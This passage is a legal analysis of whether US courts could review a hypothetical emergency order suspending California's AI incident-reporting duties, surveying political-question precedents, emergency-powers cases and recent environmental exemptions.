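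Japanese trade groups argued that a ruling could embarrass the United States by contradicting an agreement it had made with a foreign government. They had some reason to worry, because after a trial judge ordered the Secretary to certify Japan, Japan's foreign minister said that his country would carry out the second half of the deal if the United States got the order reversed. The Supreme Court still held that courts could decide the case, because it was about what duty Congress had placed on the Secretary, and judges can't avoid interpreting a statute just because the result will have "significant political overtones".

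In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite conclusion. In August 1998, after terrorists bombed two American embassies in East Africa, President Clinton ordered a missile strike on a factory in Sudan. He said it had links to Osama bin Laden and was making an ingredient for nerve gas. The owners said it made medicines, including more than half of those used in Sudan. By the time of the appeal, they had dropped their claim for money and wanted the court to declare that the United States had broken international law by not compensating them, and to order officials to retract statements tying them to terrorism.

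The judges assumed that everything the owners alleged was true and still dismissed the case, because both claims would have required a court to decide whether the strike was justified. The owners argued that officials had invented some of their explanations afterwards as a pretext. The D.C. Circuit would not examine those explanations either, because they largely repeated the President's original reasons.

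For an engineer who thinks that a foreign crisis is a pretext, this is the most discouraging part of the ruling. But the opinion also supports a narrower claim, because it separates whether the government had legal authority to act, which courts can decide, from whether acting was wise. The opinion gives the example of the statute under which the Secretary of State designates foreign terrorist organizations. A court may decide whether a group is foreign and whether it has engaged in terrorist activity, but not whether that activity threatens national security. A judge may therefore be able to review some of the findings behind an official act even when another finding is off limits.

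Four of the nine judges agreed with the result in *El-Shifa* but not with this use of the political question doctrine. Then-Judge Kavanaugh wrote that the Supreme Court had never applied the doctrine to a claim that the executive had violated a statute. He argued that if a president believes a statute invades his exclusive powers, the court should decide that question openly, because declining to decide it lets the president ignore the statute without a ruling that he may. The majority answered that Congress cannot use a statute to make federal courts decide political questions.

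The Supreme Court has not fully settled that disagreement. In *Zivotofsky*, it overturned a D.C. Circuit opinion by Judge Thomas Griffith, who also wrote that court's opinion in *El-Shifa*. Goldstein, in a law journal article, quotes a commentator who thought the justices had gone out of their way to remind the D.C. Circuit how limited the doctrine should be. But the justices did not rule out the doctrine for all statutes. Sotomayor gave the example of a law compensating officials whom the Senate had improperly "tried", which would require a court to decide the question the Supreme Court had refused to answer in *Nixon*. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit relied on *El-Shifa* again to dismiss a suit over a drone strike in Yemen. *El-Shifa* is still a strong precedent for military attacks abroad, but its force is less certain for an order about paperwork in California.

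### Three questions inside one suspension

Brennan wrote in *Baker* that the doctrine concerns political questions, not political cases. A challenge to the Thursday order raises three questions, and a judge should apply the test to each separately.

**(a) Does the law allow this duty to be suspended?** The judge reads the statute that the order cites and decides whether it allows the President to suspend SB 53's reporting rule. The judge can assume that the crisis is as grave as the President says, so answering this question requires no judgment about security. The Supreme Court decided the tariff case this way.

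The government might argue that the President has his own constitutional power over national security and that courts must not interfere with it. It made a similar argument in *Zivotofsky*, where the Secretary of State claimed that only the President may recognize foreign governments. Chief Justice Roberts replied "Perhaps" but held that courts still decide how far such a power extends. The Court also decided *Japan Whaling* despite the risk of embarrassment abroad, and that case involved an actual agreement with a foreign government. On this point, the political question argument should fail.

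**(b) Does an emergency exist?** This question is the hardest of the three for a plaintiff. The NEA does not define an emergency, so a judge would have to decide how much danger is enough, much as the voters in *Rucho* asked judges to decide how much partisanship was too much. An attack from abroad also involves foreign relations and national security, where the reasoning of *El-Shifa* is strongest. In 2020 a federal trial judge dismissed a challenge to the border wall emergency partly for these reasons. Glass, however, argues that courts should interpret "national emergency" as they would any other term in a statute.

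Courts can answer some parts of the question more easily than the whole, at least when another statute adds conditions. IEEPA, for example, requires a mainly foreign threat. Deciding whether a threat is foreign resembles deciding whether a terrorist group is foreign, which the D.C. Circuit thought a court could do. If the Thursday order described only a software failure at a company in Oakland, a judge could hold that IEEPA did not apply without deciding how dangerous the failure was.

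**(c) Is the suspension connected to that emergency?** Whether a court can decide this depends on how Congress worded the power. A statute that let the president "suspend any reporting duty during a national emergency" would not require a connection, so an engineer who argued that the suspension was useless would be arguing only that it was unwise. If the statute let the president suspend duties only where this was "necessary to deal with" the emergency, a judge would have a standard to apply, and could ask what the crisis was, what the missing reports would have contained, and how withholding them would help.

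*Japan Whaling* is a good answer to the argument the government would make, that "necessary" and "deal with" are too vague to count as a standard. The phrase at issue in that case, "diminish the effectiveness", was no more exact, and Congress had not defined it. The justices noted that even the Secretary did not claim he could refuse certification for reasons unrelated to conserving whales. A court could set the same outer limit on an AI suspension. If the official record showed that the White House wanted to save developers money and added the cyber crisis later as a justification, the order would fall outside a power to deal with cyber crises.

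A trial judge in California took a similar approach in a border wall case in 2019. The Trump administration had moved military money to the project under a statute limited to unforeseen military requirements. Glass reports that the judge did not dismiss the case as a political question and found the states' arguments on that limit strong, but denied them an injunction because they had not shown a likely injury.

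Congress can also weaken the standard by changing who applies it. If a statute says "if necessary," a judge has room to decide whether something is necessary. The judge has much less room if it says "if the President determines that it is necessary," and almost none under the border barrier law's "sole discretion." With wording like that, the government could rely on *Dalton* and might not need the political question doctrine.

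| Question | What the judge compares | Closest precedent | Is it a political question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Does the law allow it? | The order and the text of the statute | *Japan Whaling*, *Zivotofsky* | Almost certainly not |
| (b) Is there an emergency? | World events and a term that Congress left undefined | *El-Shifa*, *Rucho* | Quite possibly, unless the statute sets conditions |
| (c) Is the suspension connected to it? | The order and the emergency it describes | *Japan Whaling* | Probably not, if the statute requires a connection |

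The government could argue that (c) can't be separated from (b) because the connection depends on secret facts about the attackers, so a judge could not examine it without also judging the threat. *El-Shifa* gives that argument some support, since the court there refused to separate officials' later statements from the decision to strike. The engineer's best reply is to accept the government's account of the crisis for the sake of argument, then say that even if foreign hackers are attacking AI companies, keeping California's emergency office from learning that a model has deceived its developer doesn't help anyone.

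### Whether judges can assess AI

The most persuasive argument for dismissal is that courts lack the expertise to evaluate the suspension. A judge with no technical training would have to understand what a frontier model can do, how an attacker might use it, and whether 90 days without paperwork would help American companies stay ahead of foreign rivals. Experts disagree about much of this, and the facts may change before the court rules. In *El-Shifa*, the D.C. Circuit quoted an older description of foreign policy decisions as "delicate, complex" and involving "large elements of prophecy". That description also fits predictions about AI fairly well.

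The Supreme Court has also dismissed a case partly because judges lacked the necessary expertise. After Ohio National Guard troops killed four students at Kent State University in 1970, other students asked the federal courts to supervise how the Guard trained and armed its soldiers. In *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), the Court refused, saying it was hard to think of an area of government in which courts were less competent.

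But a subject can be difficult and still have a legal standard that courts can apply. In *Rucho*, the evidence was excellent. Justice Kagan's dissent described 3,000 alternative maps of North Carolina that an expert had generated by computer, all of which would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map did. The majority, however, had no rule for deciding how many seats were too many. In the ozone case, by contrast, the judges worked through difficult estimates of cancer risk because they had a question of standing law to answer. As Justice Sotomayor wrote in *Zivotofsky*, courts may not refuse a case within their competence just because it is difficult or the consequences are weighty.

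*Gilligan* also differs because the students wanted a court to keep supervising the Guard's training, while the engineer wants one ruling about one order. The legislature did much of the technical work when it wrote SB 53's definitions. A judge can decide, without ranking any models by capability, whether an official had power to suspend the reporting duty. If the case reaches question (c) and the judge finds the evidence hard to follow, the judge can hear experts and give the government's view extra weight rather than dismiss the case.

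This reply works less well for foreign competition. Whether incident reports slow a company down is a factual question that could be answered by counting the hours spent on them, but how much danger Californians should accept to keep American developers ahead of Chinese ones is a policy choice, and more evidence won't make it a legal question. If the President suspended the reports only to keep that lead, the engineer shouldn't ask a judge to rule that he weighed the danger wrongly. She could still argue that the statute covers only emergencies and that ordinary commercial rivalry isn't one. That argument is close to question (b), although a judge might treat it as a question about what the word "emergency" can mean.

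### Winning the right to a ruling

In *Japan Whaling*, the Court held that the dispute was justiciable but ruled 5-4 against the conservation groups. The Secretary had agreed not to certify Japan if it took no more than 400 sperm whales in each of two seasons and promised to stop whaling in 1988. The statute did not say that every country over its quota must be certified, and the majority thought that the Secretary could reasonably prefer Japan's promise to sanctions that might not work.

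The Supreme Court based that result partly on the *Chevron* rule, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. This change helps the engineer most on question (a). It helps less on question (c), because Congress can still let an official judge what is necessary, and a court may then ask only whether the official stayed within the statute's limits and acted reasonably.

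The boy's case in *Zivotofsky* followed a similar course. It went back to the lower courts and then returned to the Supreme Court, which held in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) that the passport law was unconstitutional because the president alone decides which governments the United States recognizes.

For future litigants, losing on the merits can be worse than having a case dismissed. When the D.C. Circuit dismissed *El-Shifa*, it said it was not implying that the strike was justified. It also warned that political leaders can use a court's reputation to make their own decisions look neutral. If a judge reviewed the Thursday order and upheld it by deferring to the President on its connection with the cyber crisis, the next president would have a precedent to cite. An engineer with a strong argument about the statute but little evidence about the crisis might therefore do better to raise only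 question (a).

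## Whether a US court can ask if the emergency is real

The engineer can avoid arguing about the cyber crisis only if the statute sets another condition she can dispute. If a law let the President suspend AI reporting duties "during a national emergency" and set no other condition, her only argument would be that there is no emergency.

Presidents have used emergency declarations to lift legal duties before. *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, Elizabeth Goitein's 2024 testimony to a Senate committee, lists one that suspended minimum wage rules for rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina and another that waived some legal requirements for health services during the 2009 swine flu epidemic. Few people doubted that those emergencies were real.

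The Supreme Court has never ruled on what "national emergency" means in the NEA, and it did not decide the question in the tariff case. Government lawyers, lower courts and scholars take three main positions on whether a judge may ask if an emergency exists.

### The president alone decides

Since 2025 the Trump administration has argued in cases about tariffs, deportations and troops in American cities that the president decides whether an emergency exists and that judges have almost nothing to review. Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, defended this view at length in a concurring opinion in *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2026). The case concerned President Trump's proclamation that a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua, was invading the United States.

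Ho started from the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. He reasoned that a president who must resist an invasion must be able to decide that one is happening. The president may also know things that he cannot safely tell a court. Ho quoted *Martin v. Mott* (1827), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a New York militiaman who had refused to report for duty in the War of 1812. The justices wrote that evidence of a coming invasion might not amount to "strict technical proof", and that disclosing it might reveal state secrets.

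Ho also relied on *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948). The Court let the government remove a German as an enemy alien three years after Germany surrendered, because it thought judges had "neither technical competence nor official responsibility" to decide whether the danger had passed. The Court admitted that a president might abuse such powers, but called that "a bad reason for having judges supervise their exercise".

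Some supporters of the President's position argue that even if courts can review the gang proclamation, their review is limited. The State of South Carolina (2025) and other states argued in a brief that the political question doctrine "forecloses—or at a minimum, cabins" review of the proclamation.

Ho's precedents mostly concern war and armed attack. A president who declared an emergency over a cyber crisis could use Ho's argument about secrecy, but would have more trouble using the others. The president's command of the armed forces does not obviously include control over what software companies tell a state office.

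### Courts review how the president uses the power

Glass found, however, that courts usually review how a president uses an emergency power, but not whether the emergency exists. *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), which arose from the export of laser mirrors to the Soviet Union, is an early example. A federal appeals court called the declaration of an emergency an essentially political question, but said it could check whether the government had stayed within the power Congress delegated.

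The Supreme Court did much the same during the pandemic. In *NFIB v. Department of Labor* (2022), it blocked a rule that made large employers require vaccination or weekly testing. The statute covered workplace dangers, and the majority thought that a virus people could catch anywhere was not an occupational hazard in most workplaces. The challengers therefore did not have to prove that COVID-19 was not an emergency.

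The justices also became less willing to defer to states as the pandemic went on. In May 2020 they let California limit attendance at church services. That November they blocked similar limits in New York, and Justice Gorsuch objected to further deference with the pandemic about to enter a second calendar year.

Glass points out a gap in reviewing only how the president used an emergency power. Many statutes clearly grant drastic powers once an emergency exists, so a judge doing this kind of review will find nothing wrong. The hypothetical law on AI reporting duties would be one of those statutes.

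### Courts decide whether the emergency exists

Glass therefore proposes that courts interpret "national emergency" as they interpret other vague phrases. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts "in restraint of trade", a similarly vague phrase, and judges have spent more than a century working out what it covers. Drawing on dictionaries and the law professor Mark Nevitt, Glass suggests that an emergency must be sudden and unforeseen, pose a severe threat, and need an immediate response. Judges would only have to be able to say that some things are definitely not emergencies, without agreeing on a perfect definition, and they could still give the president's reading some weight.

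Glass would limit this stricter review to what he calls partisan emergencies, which are highly controversial declarations about domestic matters. One sign of controversy would be a bill in Congress to end the emergency, which is an easy test to meet because a single member can introduce one. He also concedes that judges might divide along party lines and that a president might ignore them. When the Supreme Court heard the case of captured German saboteurs in 1942, President Roosevelt said he would have the men shot if a military tribunal convicted them, whatever the justices decided.

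Ilya Somin, a law professor who represented businesses in the tariff litigation, argues that judges should decide both the law and the facts without deferring to the president. In a 2025 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he writes that real emergencies are usually easy to recognize, and that nobody needed special training to see that Russia had invaded Ukraine. When a case does require expertise, he argues, courts can hear experts and use existing procedures for classified evidence.

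Somin would also make the government show that expert advice was the real basis for its decision. He notes that in the gang cases, the administration had rejected its own intelligence analysts' view that the Venezuelan government was not directing Tren de Aragua.

His claim that emergencies are easy to recognize is weaker for AI than for a land invasion. If foreign hackers stole the weights of a frontier model, the public might see no sign of it for months. A judge would then depend on classified evidence from the officials who declared the emergency.

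### How Congress left the word undefined

An early draft of the NEA allowed a president to declare an emergency only if he found that doing so was "essential" to preserving the Constitution or to the country's "common defense, safety, or well-being". One committee report said that this language required a grave national crisis. But the Senate Committee on Government Operations removed the language in 1976 because it seemed too broad and because a president might have treated it as a new source of power.

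The committee decided that each statute granting emergency powers should say when a president could use them. According to Goitein, most of those statutes now neither define an emergency nor set any condition beyond the declaration. The committee had wanted to avoid expanding presidential power, but its decision left presidents with no clear limit.

Goitein and Glass both reason from this history that if the committee thought even a grave-crisis standard was too generous, Congress cannot have meant to let presidents call anything an emergency. A government lawyer could answer that the committee deliberately took the standard out of the NEA, and that a judge who put one back would be rewriting the law. Nevitt, whose definition Glass borrows, thinks Congress in effect let the president decide what counts as an emergency.

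The legislative history helps a plaintiff more when the president relies on a statute such as IEEPA, which sets its own conditions. The judge can then enforce the limits that the committee expected other statutes to contain.

### The border wall rulings

President Trump's 2019 border wall declaration was a good test of the National Emergencies Act because there was little sign of a sudden crisis. Congress had refused to pay for the wall, and he declared an emergency to get the money. Goitein recounts in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that unlawful border crossings were then near a 40-year low, and that the President said publicly that he "didn't need to do this" but wanted to build faster.

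In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* (2020), the plaintiffs, including environmental groups, asked a federal trial judge in Washington to rule that no emergency existed. The judge noted that no court had ever reviewed the merits of a declaration under the NEA, and dismissed the claims under that Act as a political question. The plaintiffs had argued that they were only asking the court to interpret a word. The judge answered that "genocide" is also politically charged but has a clear legal definition, whereas the NEA gave courts no guidance on how dire a situation had to be to count as an emergency.

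One organization argued that the emergency was a pretext, which is the argument the engineer would most like to make. The judge refused to examine the President's motives. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that this was not the real reason. But that case was a claim against an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the judge found no precedent for extending the ruling to a president's declaration of emergency.

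The California judge who heard the states' border wall case in 2019 avoided the issue differently, by interpreting the statutes the President had used to move the money. These are trial court decisions, so other judges need not follow them.

### "Invasion" and the Alien Enemies Act

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 sets more specific conditions for its use than the National Emergencies Act. It lets a president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a "foreign nation or government" carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". In March 2025 President Trump invoked it against Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua.

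The Supreme Court first dealt with the proclamation in *Trump v. J.G.G.* (2025). It ruled 5-4 that detainees had to challenge the legality of their detention through habeas petitions, filed in the districts where they were being held. But Stephen Vladeck, a law professor who writes a newsletter about the Court, points out that Justice Kavanaugh said all nine justices agreed that "judicial review is available". The majority said that courts could consider "questions of interpretation and constitutionality", a phrase it took from *Ludecke*. So even *Ludecke*, the precedent Judge Ho relied on most, lets judges decide what the Act means.

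Lower courts then disagreed about the proclamation. Somin reported that by mid-2025 several judges had rejected the claim of an invasion, one had accepted that the gang's activities were a predatory incursion, and another had held that only the president could define those terms.

In September 2025 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit ruled 2-1 against the President. The panel accepted the government's account of the facts but found that it did not describe a war, an invasion or a predatory incursion (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025, *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*). Judge Leslie Southwick read those terms in the Alien Enemies Act as Congress would have understood them in 1798, when it expected a war with France (Reason, 2025). On that reading, the Act required some kind of military action.

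The full Fifth Circuit vacated the panel's ruling later that month, so it is no longer precedent. The court reheard the case in January 2026, and Eakin (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Appears Divided On President's Alien Enemies Power* that the judges seemed divided over how much to defer. On 13 August 2026 the court dismissed the appeal as moot because the government had removed all three named plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law, so an order protecting them from the 1798 Act would have had no effect. Ho and one other judge wrote that the President should have won on the merits, but the majority did not decide that question.

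Vladeck thinks the government avoided a ruling because it expected to lose. A president could try something similar with an AI suspension by withdrawing the order before an appeals court ruled. Federal judges sometimes still decide such a case if the dispute is likely to recur and too short-lived for the courts to resolve in time, and the engineer would argue that this one met both conditions.

### The National Guard rulings

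Another federal statute lets the president take control of a state's National Guard if there is an invasion or rebellion, if there is a danger of either, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". President Trump used it in 2025 after protests against immigration enforcement in several cities.

California's governor sued over the deployment in Los Angeles, and in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) a trial judge found that none of the three situations existed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that decision on hold. It rejected the government's argument that courts could not review the President's decision at all. But it gave great weight to his assessment of the facts and found enough evidence that protesters were obstructing federal officers.

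A federal judge in Oregon also applied a deferential standard but blocked the deployment to Portland, writing that deference "is not equivalent to ignoring the facts on the ground". Goitein reports that protesters there had displayed a makeshift guillotine and shone lights in officers' eyes, but that there had been no violence in the weeks before the order.

In Illinois, two lower courts rejected the claim that protests around Chicago were a rebellion or threatened to become one, according to GBH (2025). The trial judge also found the state's account of events more credible than the federal government's. The administration then asked the Supreme Court to let the deployment go ahead, and the Court refused in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025).

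The Supreme Court based that refusal on the phrase "regular forces", which its unsigned order read as probably meaning the US military, not civilian immigration officers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025). On that reading, the President could use this power only where soldiers could legally enforce the law, and the government had not shown that they could do so in Illinois. Justice Kavanaugh relied on the narrower ground that the President had not made the required finding about the military, according to a student article, *Trump v. Illinois*.

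The court's order was preliminary, as Law Dork stresses, and did not settle how closely courts may review a president's factual findings. But it gives the engineer an easy first step, which is to check whether the Thursday order contains every finding its statute requires.

| Ruling | Statute and trigger | What the court reviewed | How much it deferred on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* (2020) | NEA: "national emergency" | Neither the emergency nor the motive for declaring it | Completely |
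| *California v. Trump* (2019) | NEA, plus a statute on unforeseen military needs | The limits on moving military money | Did not decide whether an emergency existed |
| *J.G.G.* (2025) | Alien Enemies Act: "invasion or predatory incursion" | Where detainees must sue, and their right to notice | Not decided |
| *W.M.M.*, panel (2025, vacated) | Same | The meaning of the words | Heavily: it used the government's facts |
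| *W.M.M.*, full court (2026) | Same | Whether the appeal was moot | Not decided |
| *Newsom v. Trump*, Ninth Circuit (2025) | Guard statute: "unable ... to execute the laws" | Whether evidence supported the President's judgment | Heavily, but not completely |
| *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) | Same | The meaning of "regular forces" | Not decided |

### Why a specific trigger helps

"Invasion" describes a type of event, and under the 1798 Act it must come from a "foreign nation or government". The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, argued that the government could not ignore this requirement. A judge can apply it to the text of a proclamation without reading intelligence reports. "Rebellion" has a long legal history, and a court can compare a few weeks of protests with earlier rebellions.

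A court can therefore accept all the president's factual claims and still rule against him, as the Fifth Circuit panel did. This is harder under the NEA because it does not specify whose actions, what actions or how much harm would qualify as a "national emergency." But a judge who accepted Glass's definition could still take the president's account as true and ask whether it describes anything sudden, severe and urgent.

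IEEPA's requirement of an "unusual and extraordinary threat" gives a judge more to apply than the NEA does, though presidents have weakened it through routine use. Of the 79 emergencies Goitein had counted by 2024, 72 were mainly for imposing economic sanctions. In 2015 President Obama declared that the situation in Venezuela was an unusual and extraordinary threat to national security. When Venezuela's president objected, an adviser to Obama explained that the United States did not really think Venezuela posed such a threat, and that the declaration was just the usual framework for sanctions orders. After decades of such declarations, a judge might hesitate to give the words their ordinary meaning.

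### The cost of a mistake, and what Congress can do

Somin worries more about a judge who accepts a false emergency than about one who wrongly blocks the response to a real attack. People who want the president to decide alone worry most about the second mistake. If migration counts as an invasion, Somin warns, the government could claim a constitutional power to detain people without charge whenever it liked. Glass adds the example of *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The government's brief relied on a military report that officials knew contained false claims about Japanese Americans' loyalty.

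If a court wrongly blocked the order in the engineer's case, companies would have to keep filing reports during a real cyber crisis, which could distract their security staff or risk a leak. If it wrongly upheld the order, California might not learn about a dangerous model until after it had caused harm. The President's supporters could still argue that a lost lead over a foreign rival might be permanent, but they would have to explain how a few incident reports could cause that loss.

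Judge Ho pointed to Congress's control of funds and its power to impeach as checks on the president, but Goitein's testimony gives little reason to rely on Congress. The NEA requires both houses to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue, yet before 2019 members had introduced only one resolution to end one. In *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987), a federal appeals court held that an emergency continues even if Congress skips those reviews.

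Congress is a weak check on a president who wants to keep an emergency going. It did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed the resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later. During President Trump's second term, House leaders used their control of procedure to block votes on his emergencies, Goitein reported in late 2025. IEEPA originally let Congress cut off a president's powers without his signature, according to Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* (2026), but that option disappeared after *Chadha*.

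### A rivalry with China that lasts for years

A president might declare an emergency over competition with China in AI instead of over a short cyber crisis. President Biden did something similar in August 2023, when he issued Executive Order 14105. It declared a national emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and named China as one. He used the emergency to restrict certain American investments, not to lift safety duties. The order described the threat as the result of long-term strategies, so it did not depend on a sudden event.

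On the government's view, a court would have to accept an AI rivalry emergency as long as the president renewed it each year. But Ho's reasons fit this case badly. There would be no armed attack to repel and no need to decide within hours, and much of the evidence about Chinese AI would be public. The government would reply that it has secret intelligence about Chinese systems and that AI has military uses. Both may be true, but neither explains why a president needs emergency powers for a problem Congress has years to address.

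A judge who reviewed only the use of the power would accept the rivalry as an emergency and then check what the statute allows. The engineer would probably still win under IEEPA, because it does not mention suspending safety duties. She would lose under the invented law that allows suspensions "during a national emergency." Her best hope might be that judges would defer less over time, as the justices did during the pandemic. But that shift was clearest in cases about religious worship, which the Constitution protects, and there is no constitutional right to have an AI company file an incident report.

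If the judge could decide whether an emergency existed, the rivalry between the two countries would be an easier case than the cyber crisis. Both sides would agree that the countries are competing, so they would dispute only the meaning of "emergency". A rivalry that everyone can see coming and nobody expects to end soon doesn't meet Glass's requirement that an emergency be sudden and unforeseen. Somin similarly argues that trade deficits are too longstanding to be an emergency.

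Glass's limit to domestic emergencies would be a problem for the engineer, though, because a contest with China sounds foreign. Glass expects presidents to describe domestic policies as foreign threats, and he suggests that courts ask whether the subject traditionally belongs to Congress. Safety rules for American companies do, but competition with a foreign power is much closer to the president's own responsibilities, so a judge could reasonably decide either way.

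The government's strongest reply to Glass and Somin is that a long rivalry can produce a sudden crisis. If Chinese agents stole a leading model's weights on Tuesday, the Thursday order could respond to a real emergency even though the rivalry was years old. Glass leaves open whether the rapid worsening of a known problem counts as unexpected. A judge who accepted that it did would still have to decide when the emergency ended. In 2017 President Trump addressed a shortage of Air Force pilots by using the emergency that President George W. Bush had declared after the September 11 attacks. A president could likewise keep renewing an emergency over stolen weights and cite it years later to excuse companies from a safety duty unrelated to the theft.

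## How courts test the facts behind an emergency exemption

A judge who agrees to look into the facts behind the Thursday order needs a way to test them. The nearest examples come from environmental law. Since 2025 the Trump administration has cited emergencies or national security to relax rules on pollution, wildlife and power plants, and opponents have challenged four of these measures in court. None of the challenges appears to have produced a final ruling on the facts by the summer of 2026, so for now they are most useful as examples of what each side asked the court to examine. Some may have moved since, so it is worth checking the dockets before citing them. The most detailed ruling comes from a dispute in which the government made a security claim to restrict an AI company.

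### An energy emergency during record production

On 20 January 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156. The order left environmental laws in place but told agencies to use any emergency procedures they already had to approve energy projects faster. Fifteen states led by Washington sued that May. They allege that agencies used the order to cut short reviews under the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the National Historic Preservation Act, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order*.

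The two sides describe different facts. The California Attorney General's *Amended Complaint*, which lists 17 plaintiff states, describes American energy production as being at an all-time high. A brief from 17 other states that back the President, published by the Nebraska Attorney General, describes a strained grid, soaring prices and demand outpacing supply. Both accounts could be true, since a country can pump record amounts of oil while one region runs short of electricity. A judge who had to choose between them would again face the dispute over the emergency finding.

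The states have an easier argument against the agencies because some of the agencies' own rules define an emergency, which the National Emergencies Act does not. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for building in wetlands, may use special procedures when the normal wait would cause an unacceptable hazard to life, a significant loss of property, or an "immediate, unforeseen, and significant economic hardship". A judge can ask whether a particular pipeline meets that definition without deciding whether the whole country faces an emergency. Climate Case Chart's *Washington v. Trump* lists both kinds of claim, that the order exceeds the President's powers and that the agencies carried it out arbitrarily.

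The government asked the judge in March 2026 to dismiss the suit. It said the states had alleged nothing a court can review (Goldberg, 2026, *White House Says Fight Over Energy Emergency Order Is DOA*) and called their claims of harm "speculative" (Farah, 2026, *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency*). The judge had not ruled on the request by July.

### Toxic air pollution

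Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act is the closest existing model for a law that would let a president suspend AI safety duties. It lets him exempt a facility from limits on hazardous air pollutants for up to two years at a time. He must determine that the technology to meet the limit is "not available" and that the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States.

No president used this power before 2025. President Trump then exempted more than 180 facilities in six industries, according to Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026). A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions, wrote the article. The exempted facilities include 71 coal-fired power plants and every plant that makes coke, a fuel for steelmaking. Each proclamation is little more than a page long and states the two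 determinations in almost the same words.

The challengers' best evidence is the EPA's own conclusion, in October 2025, that coke plants would not "face significant immediate compliance challenges" in meeting the new standards. Six weeks later the President determined that the technology was not available. According to his proclamation, as quoted by Earthjustice (2025), no "commercially viable form" existed that would let plants comply by the deadlines. The government could use that wording to argue about timing, but the EPA had considered timing too. Some of the suspended requirements, such as regular leak checks, also need hardly any technology. According to NRDC's *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al*, most of the exempted coal plants already had the equipment installed.

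In its brief in *Tejas v. Trump* (2026), a case about the chemical plants, the U.S. government relies on legal arguments rather than on those facts. It argues that the Clean Air Act's own review procedures rule out the suit, that the court may not give orders to the President, and that the claim fails the Supreme Court's strict test for ultra vires claims. According to Just Security, the Justice Department considers even an irrational determination unreviewable once the President has made it.

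If Congress passed an AI law worded like section 112(i)(4), the engineer could learn from these cases whether a bare statement by the President is enough. They also suggest she should look for an earlier public finding by an expert agency that contradicts the order. That might be a statement from California's emergency office that incident reports help it respond to cyberattacks.

### Coal plants that could not close

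Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order power plants to run during an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or generating facilities, or "other causes". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes this as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change to the electricity system. If a plant has to break an environmental rule to obey the order, the law does not treat that as a violation, so an order can lift duties as well as impose them. An order that may conflict with environmental law can last no more than 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it.

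In May 2025 the Energy Department issued a 90-day emergency order that stopped the planned retirement of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. It has kept renewing the order, and the fifth version ran to 16 August 2026 (Michigan Attorney General, 2026), nearly 15 months after the first was issued. A governor or president who suspended AI incident reports for 90 days could also keep renewing the suspension wherever the statute allows it.

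Michigan argues that there was no emergency. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) defends the department's finding of a shortage of electricity and generating facilities in parts of the Midwest. At the D.C. Circuit hearing on 15 May 2026, the government claimed that it alone can decide whether an energy emergency exists, Inside Climate News reported. The judges still pressed both sides on how to define such an emergency, according to S&P Global.

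Congress has given the judges here a record to read and a standard for judging it, both of which they lacked for the air pollution proclamations. Challengers must first ask the Energy Department to reconsider. The department can let the request lapse without an answer, but in January 2026 it responded in writing to objections to one of the Campbell orders. The appeals court then receives the department's record and accepts the department's factual findings only if "substantial evidence" supports them.

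### Oil drilling and endangered species

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to avoid actions that would threaten a protected species' survival. A committee of senior officials can grant exemptions, normally after a hearing and a report. But the committee must grant an exemption if the Defense Secretary finds that the exemption is "necessary for reasons of national security".

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that finding on 13 March 2026 for all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. He wrote that environmental litigation was "beginning to chill oil and gas development" and identified three lawsuits, according to E&E News' *Trump officials focus on litigation in endangered species exemption*. Newsday reported that a federal judge refused to postpone the committee's meeting. The committee met on 31 March, and its six members voted unanimously for the exemption. It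 was the committee's first meeting since 1992, according to PBS News' *Trump's Endangered Species Committee exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf*.

Environmental groups then challenged the exemption itself. A complaint published by Earthjustice alleges that Gulf production was at record levels even with the protections in place. The government could answer that lawsuits discourage investment in future wells, so the damage would take years to appear. NRDC is also suing Hegseth over his finding, and that claim can go forward under the APA because he runs an agency.

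Hegseth's reasoning would be easy to adapt to AI. An official could say that safety reports slow American developers, that slower developers endanger the country, and that the reporting duty is therefore the threat. If courts accepted this, officials could justify suspending almost any law that costs a strategic industry money. A judge could guard against that by asking how much the duty slows developers and whether suspending it is "necessary".

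| Measure | Finding the law requires | Evidence the government offers | Challengers | Latest step known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
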